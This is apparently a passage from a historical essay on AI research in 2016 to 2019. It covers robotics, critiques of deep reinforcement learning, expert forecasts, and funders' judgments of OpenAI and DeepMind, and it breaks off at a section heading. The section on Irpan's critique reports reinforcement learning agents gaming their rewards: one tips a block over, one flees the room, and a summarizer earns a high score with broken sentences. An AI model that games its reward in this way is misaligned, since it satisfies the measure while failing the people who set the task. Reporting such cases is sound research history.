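| June 12, 2017 | Within six months, a robotic hand will solve a Rubik's Cube, spin a pen or spin Chinese balls | In July 2018, the hand could turn a block but not solve a cube |
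| July 12, 2017 | Within three years, robotics should be "completely solved" | In October 2019, the hand still failed at most of the hardest scrambles, and a year later OpenAI gave up robotics research |
| July 20, 2017 | The physical hand will solve the cube in September | OpenAI announced this in October 2019, about two years late |

Sutskever had reasons for optimism. Hindsight replay was quickly solving simulated tasks that earlier methods could not. OpenAI began the cube project in May 2017, and by July the hand could solve the cube in simulation. The physical hand took another 27 months to do the same. In the email of July 20, Sutskever also expected the Dota bot to beat all human players within a month, and in August it beat several leading professionals. Unlike the hand, the bot did not have to cross the reality gap, because Dota is itself software.

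Robot learning still depended on simulation after Sutskever's three years had passed. *DeXtreme* (2022) again trained a robot hand to turn a cube entirely in simulation, because the algorithms of the time needed too many attempts to learn this on a real robot. The researchers used six rewards and penalties, each with its own weight, to get the behavior they wanted.

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020 and confirmed in July 2021 that it had disbanded the team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the work, said in a 2021 podcast interview that the reason was a shortage of data. He said OpenAI could make rapid progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that other fields had much more than robotics.

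OpenAI's robotics team had generated 13,000 years of simulated experience, but all of it was of one hand with one cube, in a simulator that people had built for the purpose. A robot that does housework would have to handle thousands of different objects, and someone would have to model each of them or collect the data on real robots, as Google had done for grasping. Language researchers, by contrast, could download text on almost any subject, and later robots would draw on that text through vision-language models.

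## How critics and forecasters read the results, 2016 to 2019

Years before OpenAI gave up robotics for lack of data, critics had raised a related doubt about reinforcement learning. In December 2016, Yann LeCun of Facebook AI Research compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was only the cherry, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*. He ranked them by how much information each gives a machine to learn from in a single trial.

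### A game result and a page of text

LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from the following month, put rough numbers on the three. A reward supplies a few bits per trial, a human label 10 to 10,000, and the prediction of video frames millions. The information in an outcome depends on the probability p that the learner gave it beforehand:

information = −log₂ p bits

The result of a Go game between two evenly matched players contains 1 bit, because each player has a 1/2 probability of winning. A label from ImageNet's 1,000 categories contains about 10 bits if all the categories are equally likely. If a language model gives each correct next word on a 500-word page a probability of 1/100, each word contains about 6.6 bits and the whole page contains about 3,300.

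The page therefore contains over 3,000 times as much information as the game result, although the game took about 150 moves. The results of an uneven match contain even less information, averaging about 0.01 bits each if one side wins 999 games out of 1,000.

By this count, the results of the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days contain no more information than about 1,500 pages of text. But AlphaGo Zero also learned from its search, which supplied a target for every move, so its success is weak evidence that reward alone is enough. LeCun's figures are also per trial. A laboratory that can simulate millions of games can make up for learning little from each one, but a laboratory working with physical robots cannot compensate in this way.

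LeCun warned that the bits from prediction are "unreliable". The number of bits measures how much there is to learn from, but not how much of it is useful. For example, a language model that learns whether a writer prefers "big" or "large" has gained information but hardly any understanding.

LeCun wanted machines to acquire common sense by predicting what they observe, and his main example was video. He expected a machine to build a model of the world this way and use it to try out actions before taking them. His slides included missing words in a text as one of many things a machine could learn to fill in, but he did not conclude that laboratories should build language models.

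Video was difficult to predict because the future is uncertain. If a ball could roll left or right, a network trained to minimize its average error produces a blurred mixture of the two. LeCun hoped to solve this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones. He called them "extremely promising" but admitted that the video results were far from a complete solution. A language model avoids the blur more easily because it can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each.

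LeCun added that the comparison was not a jab at reinforcement learning, which Facebook also worked on. However, he thought reinforcement learning without a model of the world worked in games but not really in the real world.

### The same program, run twice

Other critics questioned how reliable the published scores were. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested four popular methods, including PPO, on simulated robots from OpenAI's Gym. They ran one method ten times on HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot rewarded for running. Between runs they changed only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the program's other random choices.

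"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" (2017) split ten runs of the same method into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave only a 0.16% chance of such a gap between groups from the same method. A researcher who labeled the groups as different methods could have reported that one improved on the other.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, however, and a researcher who looks for the split with the largest gap will find a larger one than a random split would give. The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often. The problem mattered because every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a follow-up on choosing the number of runs.

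The programmer's choices affected scores as much as chance did. Henderson and colleagues ran three published programs for the same method, trust region policy optimization, with the same settings and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. With PPO, a larger policy network cut the score on Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 2,790 to 61. With another method, a larger network seemed to raise the score on HalfCheetah. A laboratory could unintentionally make a rival's method look bad by using a different program or network.

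Even a correct score could be misleading. In the Swimmer task, a simulated robot could score about 130 by curling up and flailing, and three of the four methods averaged less than that. Henderson and colleagues asked researchers to publish their code and all their settings, run more trials, test whether differences are significant, and show videos of what the agents do.

These findings cast doubt mainly on claims that one method beats another, and less on the famous matches. AlphaGo's win over Lee did not depend on averaging results over random seeds, and OpenAI trained a champion-level Dota network twice. But smaller laboratories could not easily afford enough training runs to tell a better method from a lucky result. Results still vary with the seed. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that five PPO runs with the same seed produced matching learning curves on a simulated hovering task, while the curves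 from five runs with different seeds varied widely.

### Irpan's case against deep RL

In February 2018, Irpan, who used deep reinforcement learning for robots at Google, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018). He wrote that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this was right at least 70% of the time.

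One reason was sample efficiency, meaning how much experience a method needs to reach a given level of skill. The best version of DQN at the time needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, before its median score across 57 Atari games matched a human's. Most people pick up such a game within minutes. The original DQN had not reached that level even after 200 million frames. DeepMind had also taught simulated figures to run over obstacles, which took 64 machines or processors more than 100 hours. Irpan compared this with a planning method from 2012 that controlled similar figures almost in real time with no training. He acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because the older method could use the simulator to predict the results of each movement, but that may not matter to someone who only wants the robot to move.

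Rewards were also hard to design. In one experiment, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. It learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. A colleague of Irpan's trained an agent to cross a room, and the attempt ended if it left the area. Because the agent mostly collected negative rewards, it learned to leave as quickly as possible. Salesforce trained a program to summarize news by maximizing a standard score for summaries. The program got the highest score but produced broken sentences, so the company used a different program. Rewarding only the finished task avoids such shortcuts but makes rewards sparse.

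Irpan thought agents failed more often by settling on a poor habit than by finding a clever trick. One HalfCheetah agent learned to move forward on its back. He guessed that it first fell forward because that earned more reward than standing still, then flipped over for slightly more, after which sliding was easier than getting up and learning to run.

Results varied from run to run even on Gym's pendulum, one of the simplest tasks, in which the agent must balance a rod upright. Irpan's working program failed in three of ten runs. "A 30% failure rate counts as working," he wrote, adding that if a supervised program failed that often, he would be sure it had a bug. In a comment Irpan quotes, Karpathy blamed the difficulty of working out which actions deserve credit and the low "supervision bitrate", which is close to LeCun's complaint.

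Irpan could find only two convincing practical uses of deep reinforcement learning, both at Google: saving power in data centers and designing neural networks. The second supports his explanation of when the method works. A program had learned to design leading networks after trying 12,800, far fewer than the millions of trials that many other tasks required. It was rewarded for the networks' accuracy, which was what the researchers wanted, and even a rise from 70% to 71% gave it useful feedback. Irpan also listed other conditions that help, including experience that is easy to generate, self-play and quick feedback. Go and Dota met most of these conditions, but few jobs outside games do.

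Irpan acknowledged that some of the stories about odd behavior were secondhand, and he chose his examples for their failures. He expected the field to improve. The possible routes he listed included learning the reward from human ratings and using reinforcement learning only to fine-tune a system that had already learned in another way, as AlphaGo had. Laboratories later used both methods to train language models.

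About two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had since tackled most of these problems, pointing to methods that use less data, learn from people's preferences and cope with unfamiliar settings. Researchers had made progress on each, but OpenAI's robotic hand had still needed 13,000 simulated years of training to learn to manipulate one cube.

### Frostbite and what people already know

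Cognitive scientists thought more efficient training would not be enough. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) examined how DQN learned Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The player must step on each floe while it is white, avoid bears and birds, and reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

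After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after about two hours. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but after two hours of play one of them was still below 3.5%, little better than random play. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert on YouTube for two minutes, played for 15 to 20 minutes, and matched or beat the professional's average of 4,335 points.

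Lake and colleagues cared as much about what the players had learned as about how fast they learned it. A person who knows how the floes in Frostbite move and what the bears do can immediately plan for a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once, or beating a friend by only a few points. DQN's network estimates how many points each action will bring. These estimates are of little use for other goals, so the network would need retraining for each one.

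"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" argued that machines should build models of causes and effects, combine familiar parts into new ideas, and use earlier learning to learn faster. It also proposed giving machines two kinds of knowledge that infants have early on. One is basic physics, such as that objects are solid and continue to exist when out of sight. The other is basic psychology, such as that people have goals, which helps a learner watching an expert work out what the expert is trying to do.

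A reviewer objected that comparing people with DQN was unfair, because people bring years of experience to a new game while DQN starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They argued that people never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn as people do needs prior knowledge from somewhere.

In *Building machines that learn and think for themselves* (2017), Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind, including Legg and Hassabis, agreed with most of this, and with the list of ingredients, among them models of the world. But they wanted agents to build those models themselves, with as little hand-engineering as possible, because nobody has ready-made models for most real problems. Another reply, *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* (2017), argued that neural networks could acquire prior knowledge by learning. The reinforcement learning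 pioneer Rich Sutton later made a more general case against building in human knowledge in his essay "The Bitter Lesson".

Both sides thought that an agent needs to know a lot before it starts a new task, but they disagreed about how much of that knowledge people should design. Lake and colleagues said their argument held whether infants are born with such knowledge or learn it early.

### Marcus and the odd numbers

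The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) extended the criticism from games to neural networks in general. *Deep Learning* listed ten problems, including a need for huge amounts of data, poor transfer to new situations and no natural way to represent the structure of a sentence. Researchers at the company Vicarious had trained a successor of DQN on Breakout, and it failed when they moved the paddle up or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that it had never learned what a paddle or a wall is. He saw the same weakness in the reading systems that distracting sentences had fooled.

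His clearest example was an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to output the same number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could then repeat some new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Given 15 (1111), for instance, they output 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A program with the rule "output = input" works for every number because it treats the input as a variable.

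Marcus proposed combining neural networks, which are good at perception, with programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. He also suggested starting with some built-in concepts, such as space, time and objects. He cited convolutional networks as a successful example of built-in structure. He considered LeCun's plan to predict video useful but insufficient, because the resulting systems would still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables.

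Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former co-chair of a leading AI conference, called Marcus's article disappointing. He said that neural networks learn internal representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs, and that neural translation worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. LeCun agreed and said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, Marcus answered that he had never proposed abandoning deep learning.

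The failures that Marcus cited were real, but they did not show that symbols would fix them. He had suggested 8th-grade science questions, some of which require inference and general knowledge, as a challenge to push systems beyond supervised learning on large datasets. Twenty months later, Aristo did very well on such an exam, mostly because of language models that had no explicit rules. Those models had first learned from large amounts of text, which was not among the four places Marcus had suggested looking for prior knowledge.

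### What researchers expected in 2016

Critics and laboratory leaders were a small, outspoken group. For a wider view, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 responded between May 3 and June 28, 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Most respondents worked at universities.

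The survey asked when 32 specific tasks would become feasible. A random subset of at least 24 people considered each one. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 25 or 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The table adds each median to 2016 and compares it with what happened:

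| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (2020) | By 2017, programs had beaten professionals in two-player games, but not in this tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6 years (2022) | In October 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years (2025) | In 2020, Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 standard games |
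| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 17.6 years (2034) | AlphaGo Zero used 4.9 million games in 2017, about 100 times Lee Sedol's estimated total |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 years (2022) | Not by 2022 |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 8.4 years (2024) | Not by 2024 |
| Translate about as well as a bilingual amateur | 8 years (2024) | About 2023, with large language models, though no single test fixes the date |
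| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 years (2024) | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex |
| Write a high school history essay that would get a high grade | 9.6 years (2026) | 2022, with ChatGPT |

The respondents expected robots to fold laundry four years before programs could write a good essay, but programs wrote good essays first. Their forecasts about games were more accurate. They also shared the critics' concern about sample efficiency. AlphaGo had already won at Go with unlimited practice, but they expected that a program limited to a human amount of practice would not win until eight years after programs could write a good essay.

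The survey's respondents were asked when machines would be able to do particular tasks, but not how. Someone who expected machines to write good essays by 2026 might have been thinking of a language model, a knowledge base, or an agent that had learned language in a simulated world. The answers are therefore evidence of which abilities seemed near, but only indirectly of which research route seemed best. Different people also answered different questions, so small gaps between the medians mean little.

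The wording also makes the outcomes uncertain. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to, and nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done. AlphaStar's rank doesn't show that it would have won half its games against the very best players. The Python question was about a system that receives only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, but Codex had learned from public code, which contains many sorting programs, so a strict judge might reject it.

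Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged which of the 32 tasks had been achieved by February 2023. He counted 10, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, while the forecasts implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for every task would score 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, or 0.21 in another version of Levermore's post. They were fairly good at predicting how many tasks would be achieved, but worse at predicting which areas would advance fastest. Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and games and robots more slowly. His conclusion about games differs from what the table suggests, partly because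 he judged more tasks and partly because near misses such as AlphaStar can be counted either way.

Long-range forecasts depended even more on how the question was worded. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Others were asked nearly the same question about every occupation, and they put the 50% mark at 122 years.

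*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019, after OpenAI Five, the Rubik's Cube hand and the first large pre-trained language models. Researchers now expected machines to manage several of the specific tasks sooner. But they gave a 50% chance that machines could do almost everything people do by 2060, compared with 2061 in the earlier survey.

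## How funders judged the laboratories, 2014 to 2019

Funders had to decide which laboratories to pay, and some admitted that they could not judge the research. The funders explained their choices in announcements, budget documents and, in OpenAI's case, private emails that lawsuits later made public.

### Google buys DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for an undisclosed price, which press reports put at between $400 million and $650 million. DeepMind had no product, and its best-known result was a program that learned to play seven Atari games. In March, Google's chief executive, Larry Page, showed the program at the TED conference and stressed that the same program had learned all the games. He then speculated about what such intelligence could do for a person's schedule.

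DeepMind lost about £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, according to the accounts that British law requires it to publish. Its 2018 revenue of about £103 million came from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The losses show how much Alphabet would spend on a laboratory whose most famous results were in games, but they are a poor measure of what the research was worth to Alphabet, because it was both owner and customer.

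The purchase also gave DeepMind access to Google's computers. In a July 2017 email to Musk that OpenAI later published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 graphics processors, compared with OpenAI's 600, and had rented 5,000 to DeepMind for AlphaGo.

### Paying for common sense

Paul Allen and DARPA were less impressed by Go. In February 2018, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (2018) announced that Allen would give it $125 million over three years. This doubled its budget, according to Inside Philanthropy's *What's Behind Paul Allen's Big New Give for Artificial Intelligence?* The money was for existing projects, including Aristo, and a new one on common sense, Project Alexandria. The announcement gave no separate figure for Alexandria.

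Allen said that AI still lacked the common sense of a ten-year-old. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute, said that no AI system in use could reliably answer a broad range of simple questions, such as whether socks put in a drawer would still be there the next day. He added that AlphaGo had beaten a champion without knowing that Go is a board game. The institute planned to develop tests of common sense, collect everyday knowledge from large numbers of people, and combine it with the results of its reading and vision projects in one store of knowledge for other AI systems to use. The plan returned to the knowledge-base route but relied more on machine learning and crowds of online workers. Gary Marcus welcomed the project and called common sense "the precondition for general intelligence".

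DARPA announced its Machine Common Sense program in October 2018, as part of a $2 billion AI campaign described in Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists only $13.5 million for the program in 2019 and $16.8 million in 2020. The exhibit also describes the reasoning of recent AI systems, including those for chess and Go, as "narrow and highly specialized".

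In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, the program's manager, Gunning (2018), called the lack of common sense perhaps the biggest barrier between such systems and general AI. He wrote that knowledge bases had not removed it. People had spent 35 years entering common sense by hand into a system called Cyc, but its sharply defined symbols never quite matched human concepts. A newer program, NELL, had run day and night since 2010 and collected 120 million statements from the web, but it generally did not understand them well enough to do more than look up simple answers.

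Like Hassabis, Gunning thought grounding might be the most important missing piece. A person who is asked whether an elephant can fit through a doorway probably pictures the elephant and the doorway instead of recalling a stored fact.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), set out two approaches. In one, a program would learn about objects, places and other agents from experience, as a child does. DARPA planned to test it with experiments that psychologists use on infants up to 18 months old. Infants are surprised when an object seems to jump from one place to another, for example, so the program would have to signal surprise too. By the fourth year, DARPA wanted it to match infants' expectations on 80% of the developmental milestones.

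In the other approach, a program would read the web "like a research librarian" and answer questions from five sets that the Allen Institute was preparing. The target was 50% correct in the first year, rising by ten percentage points a year to 80% in the fourth. DARPA was funding a goal and a test more than a particular route, since teams working on this part could use any technique, including a language model. But when Gunning listed the recent advances that made the problem worth another try, he mentioned word vectors and programs that predict video, and did not mention language models.

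### A grant for a seat on the board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco organization that funds work on risks from advanced AI, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance.

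Open Philanthropy wanted to have close ties to a laboratory that was openly trying to build transformative AI, advanced the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best, and said working closely with OpenAI would probably achieve more than "supporting any particular line of research". The grant is therefore evidence that Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to be important whichever method turned out to work.

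That assessment relied largely on technical advisers, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers. They shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this and said it had also talked to several other organizations.

### What OpenAI told Musk

OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI says that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

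OpenAI had far less money than Google and needed results that people would notice. In February 2016, Musk asked for something significant within six to nine months "to show that we are for real". He did not specify what kind of result he wanted, but wrote that it should make talented people around the world pay attention, even if it was not a huge breakthrough.

By July 2017, Sutskever was telling Musk that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year, and that more impressive results would require more money. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He thought general AI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

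On August 11, after the Dota bot beat leading professionals one against one, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that it was time for the next step and called the win "the triggering event." He did not explain in the email what the win had proved. According to OpenAI, the next step was to create a for-profit company, but six weeks of negotiations broke down because Musk wanted control. On that account, the win changed how OpenAI hoped to raise money, but this doesn't show whether Musk thought self-play would lead to general AI.

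On January 31, 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied the same day that the past five years had produced two major demonstrations of working systems, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot. He wrote that on the software side OpenAI had "a credible path" in self-play among competing agents, which Dota and AlphaGo had validated.

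Brockman put other achievements in a secondary list of breakthroughs popular with practitioners. It included AlexNet, DQN and several methods for generating pictures or sound, but no general-purpose language model. The only two language entries were on translation, one for work Sutskever had done at Google and one for a Facebook method that learned without translated sentence pairs.

The ranking helped Brockman answer a donor who thought OpenAI was failing, because counting major demonstrations put OpenAI level with DeepMind. Counting published papers would have been less flattering, and he told Musk that OpenAI did not encourage writing them. But the argument was probably sincere, since Sutskever had made the case for self-play to Musk seven months earlier. "Validated" was too strong, because most work lacks the clear winner and unlimited practice that Dota and Go offer. Brockman acknowledged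 that deep learning could not yet learn from as little experience as people do.

Musk resigned as co-chair of OpenAI in February 2018 and suggested that it try to raise billions of dollars a year. In December 2018, after OpenAI Five had beaten strong amateur teams, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. In his emails, he complained about money, management and the board, but did not question OpenAI's decision to work on games.

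OpenAI selected these emails to show that Musk had supported a for-profit company. The remarks about Dota and self-play were incidental to that argument, so OpenAI had less reason to choose emails for those remarks. However, other emails may have discussed language more.

### Microsoft does the sums

Microsoft's private view of OpenAI became public through the same lawsuit, Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in 2026. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and cautioned that Musk's side had selected them to support its claims. The documents are a partial record, and some figures and names are blacked out.

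OpenAI rented much of its computing power from cloud providers, companies that let customers use their data centers over the internet. It started with Amazon and moved to Microsoft's service, Azure, in 2016. An internal Microsoft presentation from that August gave the reasons for wanting OpenAI as a customer, which included taking a prominent client from Amazon, drawing attention to Azure's new graphics processors and attracting developers. These are the terms of the two deals, and of the one Altman proposed next:

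| Deal | Value of the computing | OpenAI's payment | Provider's expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon, up to 2016 | $50 million | $10 million | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft, 2016 | $60 million | $10 million | $15 million over three years |
| Altman's request to Microsoft, 2017 | About $300 million | Part of the cost | About $150 million |

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, congratulated Altman on the day of the Dota win. Altman soon wrote back to propose a partnership on the five-against-five game. He asked for "probably something like $300M at Azure list prices", according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, but OpenAI could pay only part of that. Altman predicted major breakthroughs and said the result would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI.

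Microsoft's list price for the 2016 deal was $1.15 an hour per graphics processor. At that price, $300 million would rent about 30,000 of them for a year. The $300 million was more than twice what Allen promised his institute for three years, and about ten times what DARPA budgeted for the first two years of Machine Common Sense.

Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella that the expected loss made the deal "a non-starter". He wrote in an email, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, that the deal would make sense only if it brought in more than $500 million of new revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently. He was willing to treat a smaller loss as a marketing expense, because Altman's and Musk's names would help Azure. But Microsoft's marketing staff had understood from Nadella that the company did not want to promote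 "machines beating humans", which made even a famous win less useful.

Altman then offered to work with Microsoft's Xbox games business and share OpenAI's technology in return for more support. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to pay for another $35 million to $50 million of computing that OpenAI wanted.

The discussion resumed in January 2018, three weeks before Brockman told Musk that Dota had validated self-play. Nadella had heard that Musk was telling people OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in general AI. "Overall I can't tell what research they are doing," he wrote, in an email quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). He couldn't tell how it would help Microsoft either, but he thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than Microsoft's own teams or any of its other partners.

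His colleagues were more doubtful. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that a breakthrough was near, and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as only a source of graphics processors. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of a breakthrough. He thought Altman was "all about gaming and beating human champions", perhaps because of DeepMind. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher, suspected that the Dota work was meant to support Musk's warnings about the power of AI. Horvitz had suggested to Brockman that they work together on AI that extends human abilities, but had sensed little interest.

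The executives also worried about turning OpenAI down. Scott thought it might leave for Amazon and criticize Azure. He wrote that OpenAI was recruiting well and quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers, but he wasn't sure this was worth the price. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and then produce a big innovation that Amazon would share in. Microsoft rejected the deal anyway, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud.

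### Kevin Scott's change of mind

On June 12, 2019, Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email that later became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Internal Tech Emails' *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2024) reproduces the main passage. Scott wrote that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to see whose reinforcement learning system could perform "the most impressive game-playing stunt", and that this "was a mistake". He began to take them more seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built to make language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate.

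Scott used "infrastructure" to mean everything from data centers and chips to the software for training large models. According to *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024), Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its own models because its infrastructure was not good enough. Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

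Scott's mistake was to overlook the skills a laboratory needs to win a game, though he did not write that the games had been a good route to general AI after all. The Dota work had been mostly engineering, and a laboratory can apply the same skills to a different problem. The matches also brought OpenAI publicity, which helped with recruiting and donors.

A funder could learn a good deal about OpenAI from Dota but little about self-play. Brockman confused the two in his email by treating a successful demonstration as proof that the route was right. Scott had made the opposite error in 2018, when his doubts about a breakthrough led him to undervalue OpenAI. Scott's later email discusses three laboratories at once and much of it is blacked out, so it does not show how much of OpenAI's language work depended on what the laboratory had built for games.

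In the same month, Scott and chief financial officer Amy Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. GeekWire reported on their memo during the 2026 trial. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead with its own training infrastructure, and that catching up alone would be long and risky because Microsoft lacked the experience and talent. Azure also needed a customer whose demands would show what it had to build next, so OpenAI's need for computing, which had made the Dota deal too expensive in 2017, was now one of the reasons to invest.

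The new terms also addressed the complaint that Microsoft was only renting out hardware. Microsoft got a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from that computing than from the investment, whose returns OpenAI had capped.

Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI rather than invest in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he and Scott chose to invest because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches at the time. He said this years later, after ChatGPT had made the choice look wise and while Microsoft was a defendant in the case. Scott's email is better evidence because he wrote it before the investment, and in it he also gives language models as the reason he stopped dismissing the laboratories.

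## The language results that changed the ranking, 2017 to 2019

In 2015, two Google researchers pre-trained a network to predict text and then fine-tuned it on a labeled task, so that it did not have to learn the language from the labeled examples alone. The language models that made Kevin Scott take the AI laboratories seriously in 2019 used the same idea.

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, tried this on film reviews that a network had to label as positive or negative. They used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network that is better at retaining information from earlier in a text. Trained only on labeled reviews, it got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong. Pre-training it with language modeling lowered the error rate to 7.64% (the figure in their table; their text gives 8.98%). Pre-training it to read a whole review and then reproduce it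 did slightly better, at 7.24%. Dai and Le suspected that language modeling teaches a network only enough to predict the next few words. On a set of much shorter reviews, language modeling pre-training made the results slightly worse. The paper was good evidence for learning from unlabeled text, but it did not suggest that language modeling was the best way to do so.

In early 2016, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained much larger recurrent language models on about 800 million words. They measured perplexity, which is lower for a better model:

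perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ) ), with the sum running over the N words of a test text

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If it gives every correct word a probability of 1/30, its perplexity is 30, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. The best earlier single model had a perplexity of 51.3, and the one built by Jozefowicz and colleagues reached 30.0 with about a twentieth as many parameters. Their best models were the largest that fit into a graphics card's memory. They considered language modeling crucial to understanding language, but they tested their models only on predicting words, so the results did not show what else such a model could do.

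Later that year, Ramachandran, Liu and Le used language models as the starting point for both the encoder and the decoder of a network, in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016).

### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI got a more surprising result in April 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took a month on four graphics cards. As the network reads, it keeps updating a list of 4,096 numbers. One of these numbers tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had given the network such labels. This number probably helped with prediction, because someone who has just complained about a product is more likely to write "returned it" than "love it".

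Radford and colleagues labeled 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly using only this one number and a cutoff. Using all 4,096 numbers raised the score to 92.9%, while the best system at the time scored 94.1%. On a set of single sentences from film reviews, the network set a record of 91.8%, and it needed only a few hundred labeled examples to beat all earlier systems. When the researchers fixed the sentiment number at its positive value, the network generated positive reviews.

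The network did worse outside the subject it was trained on. It was poor at judging how similar two picture captions were. On Yelp business reviews, increasing the number of labeled examples 10,000-fold raised its accuracy by only a little over one percentage point. Radford and colleagues thought that a larger network and a wider mix of text might help.

Sutskever did not describe this work in the update he sent Musk two months later, which OpenAI has since published. The only language research it described was on agents inventing their own language, though it ended by mentioning a few smaller projects, which may have included the sentiment neuron.

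### One pre-trained model for many tasks

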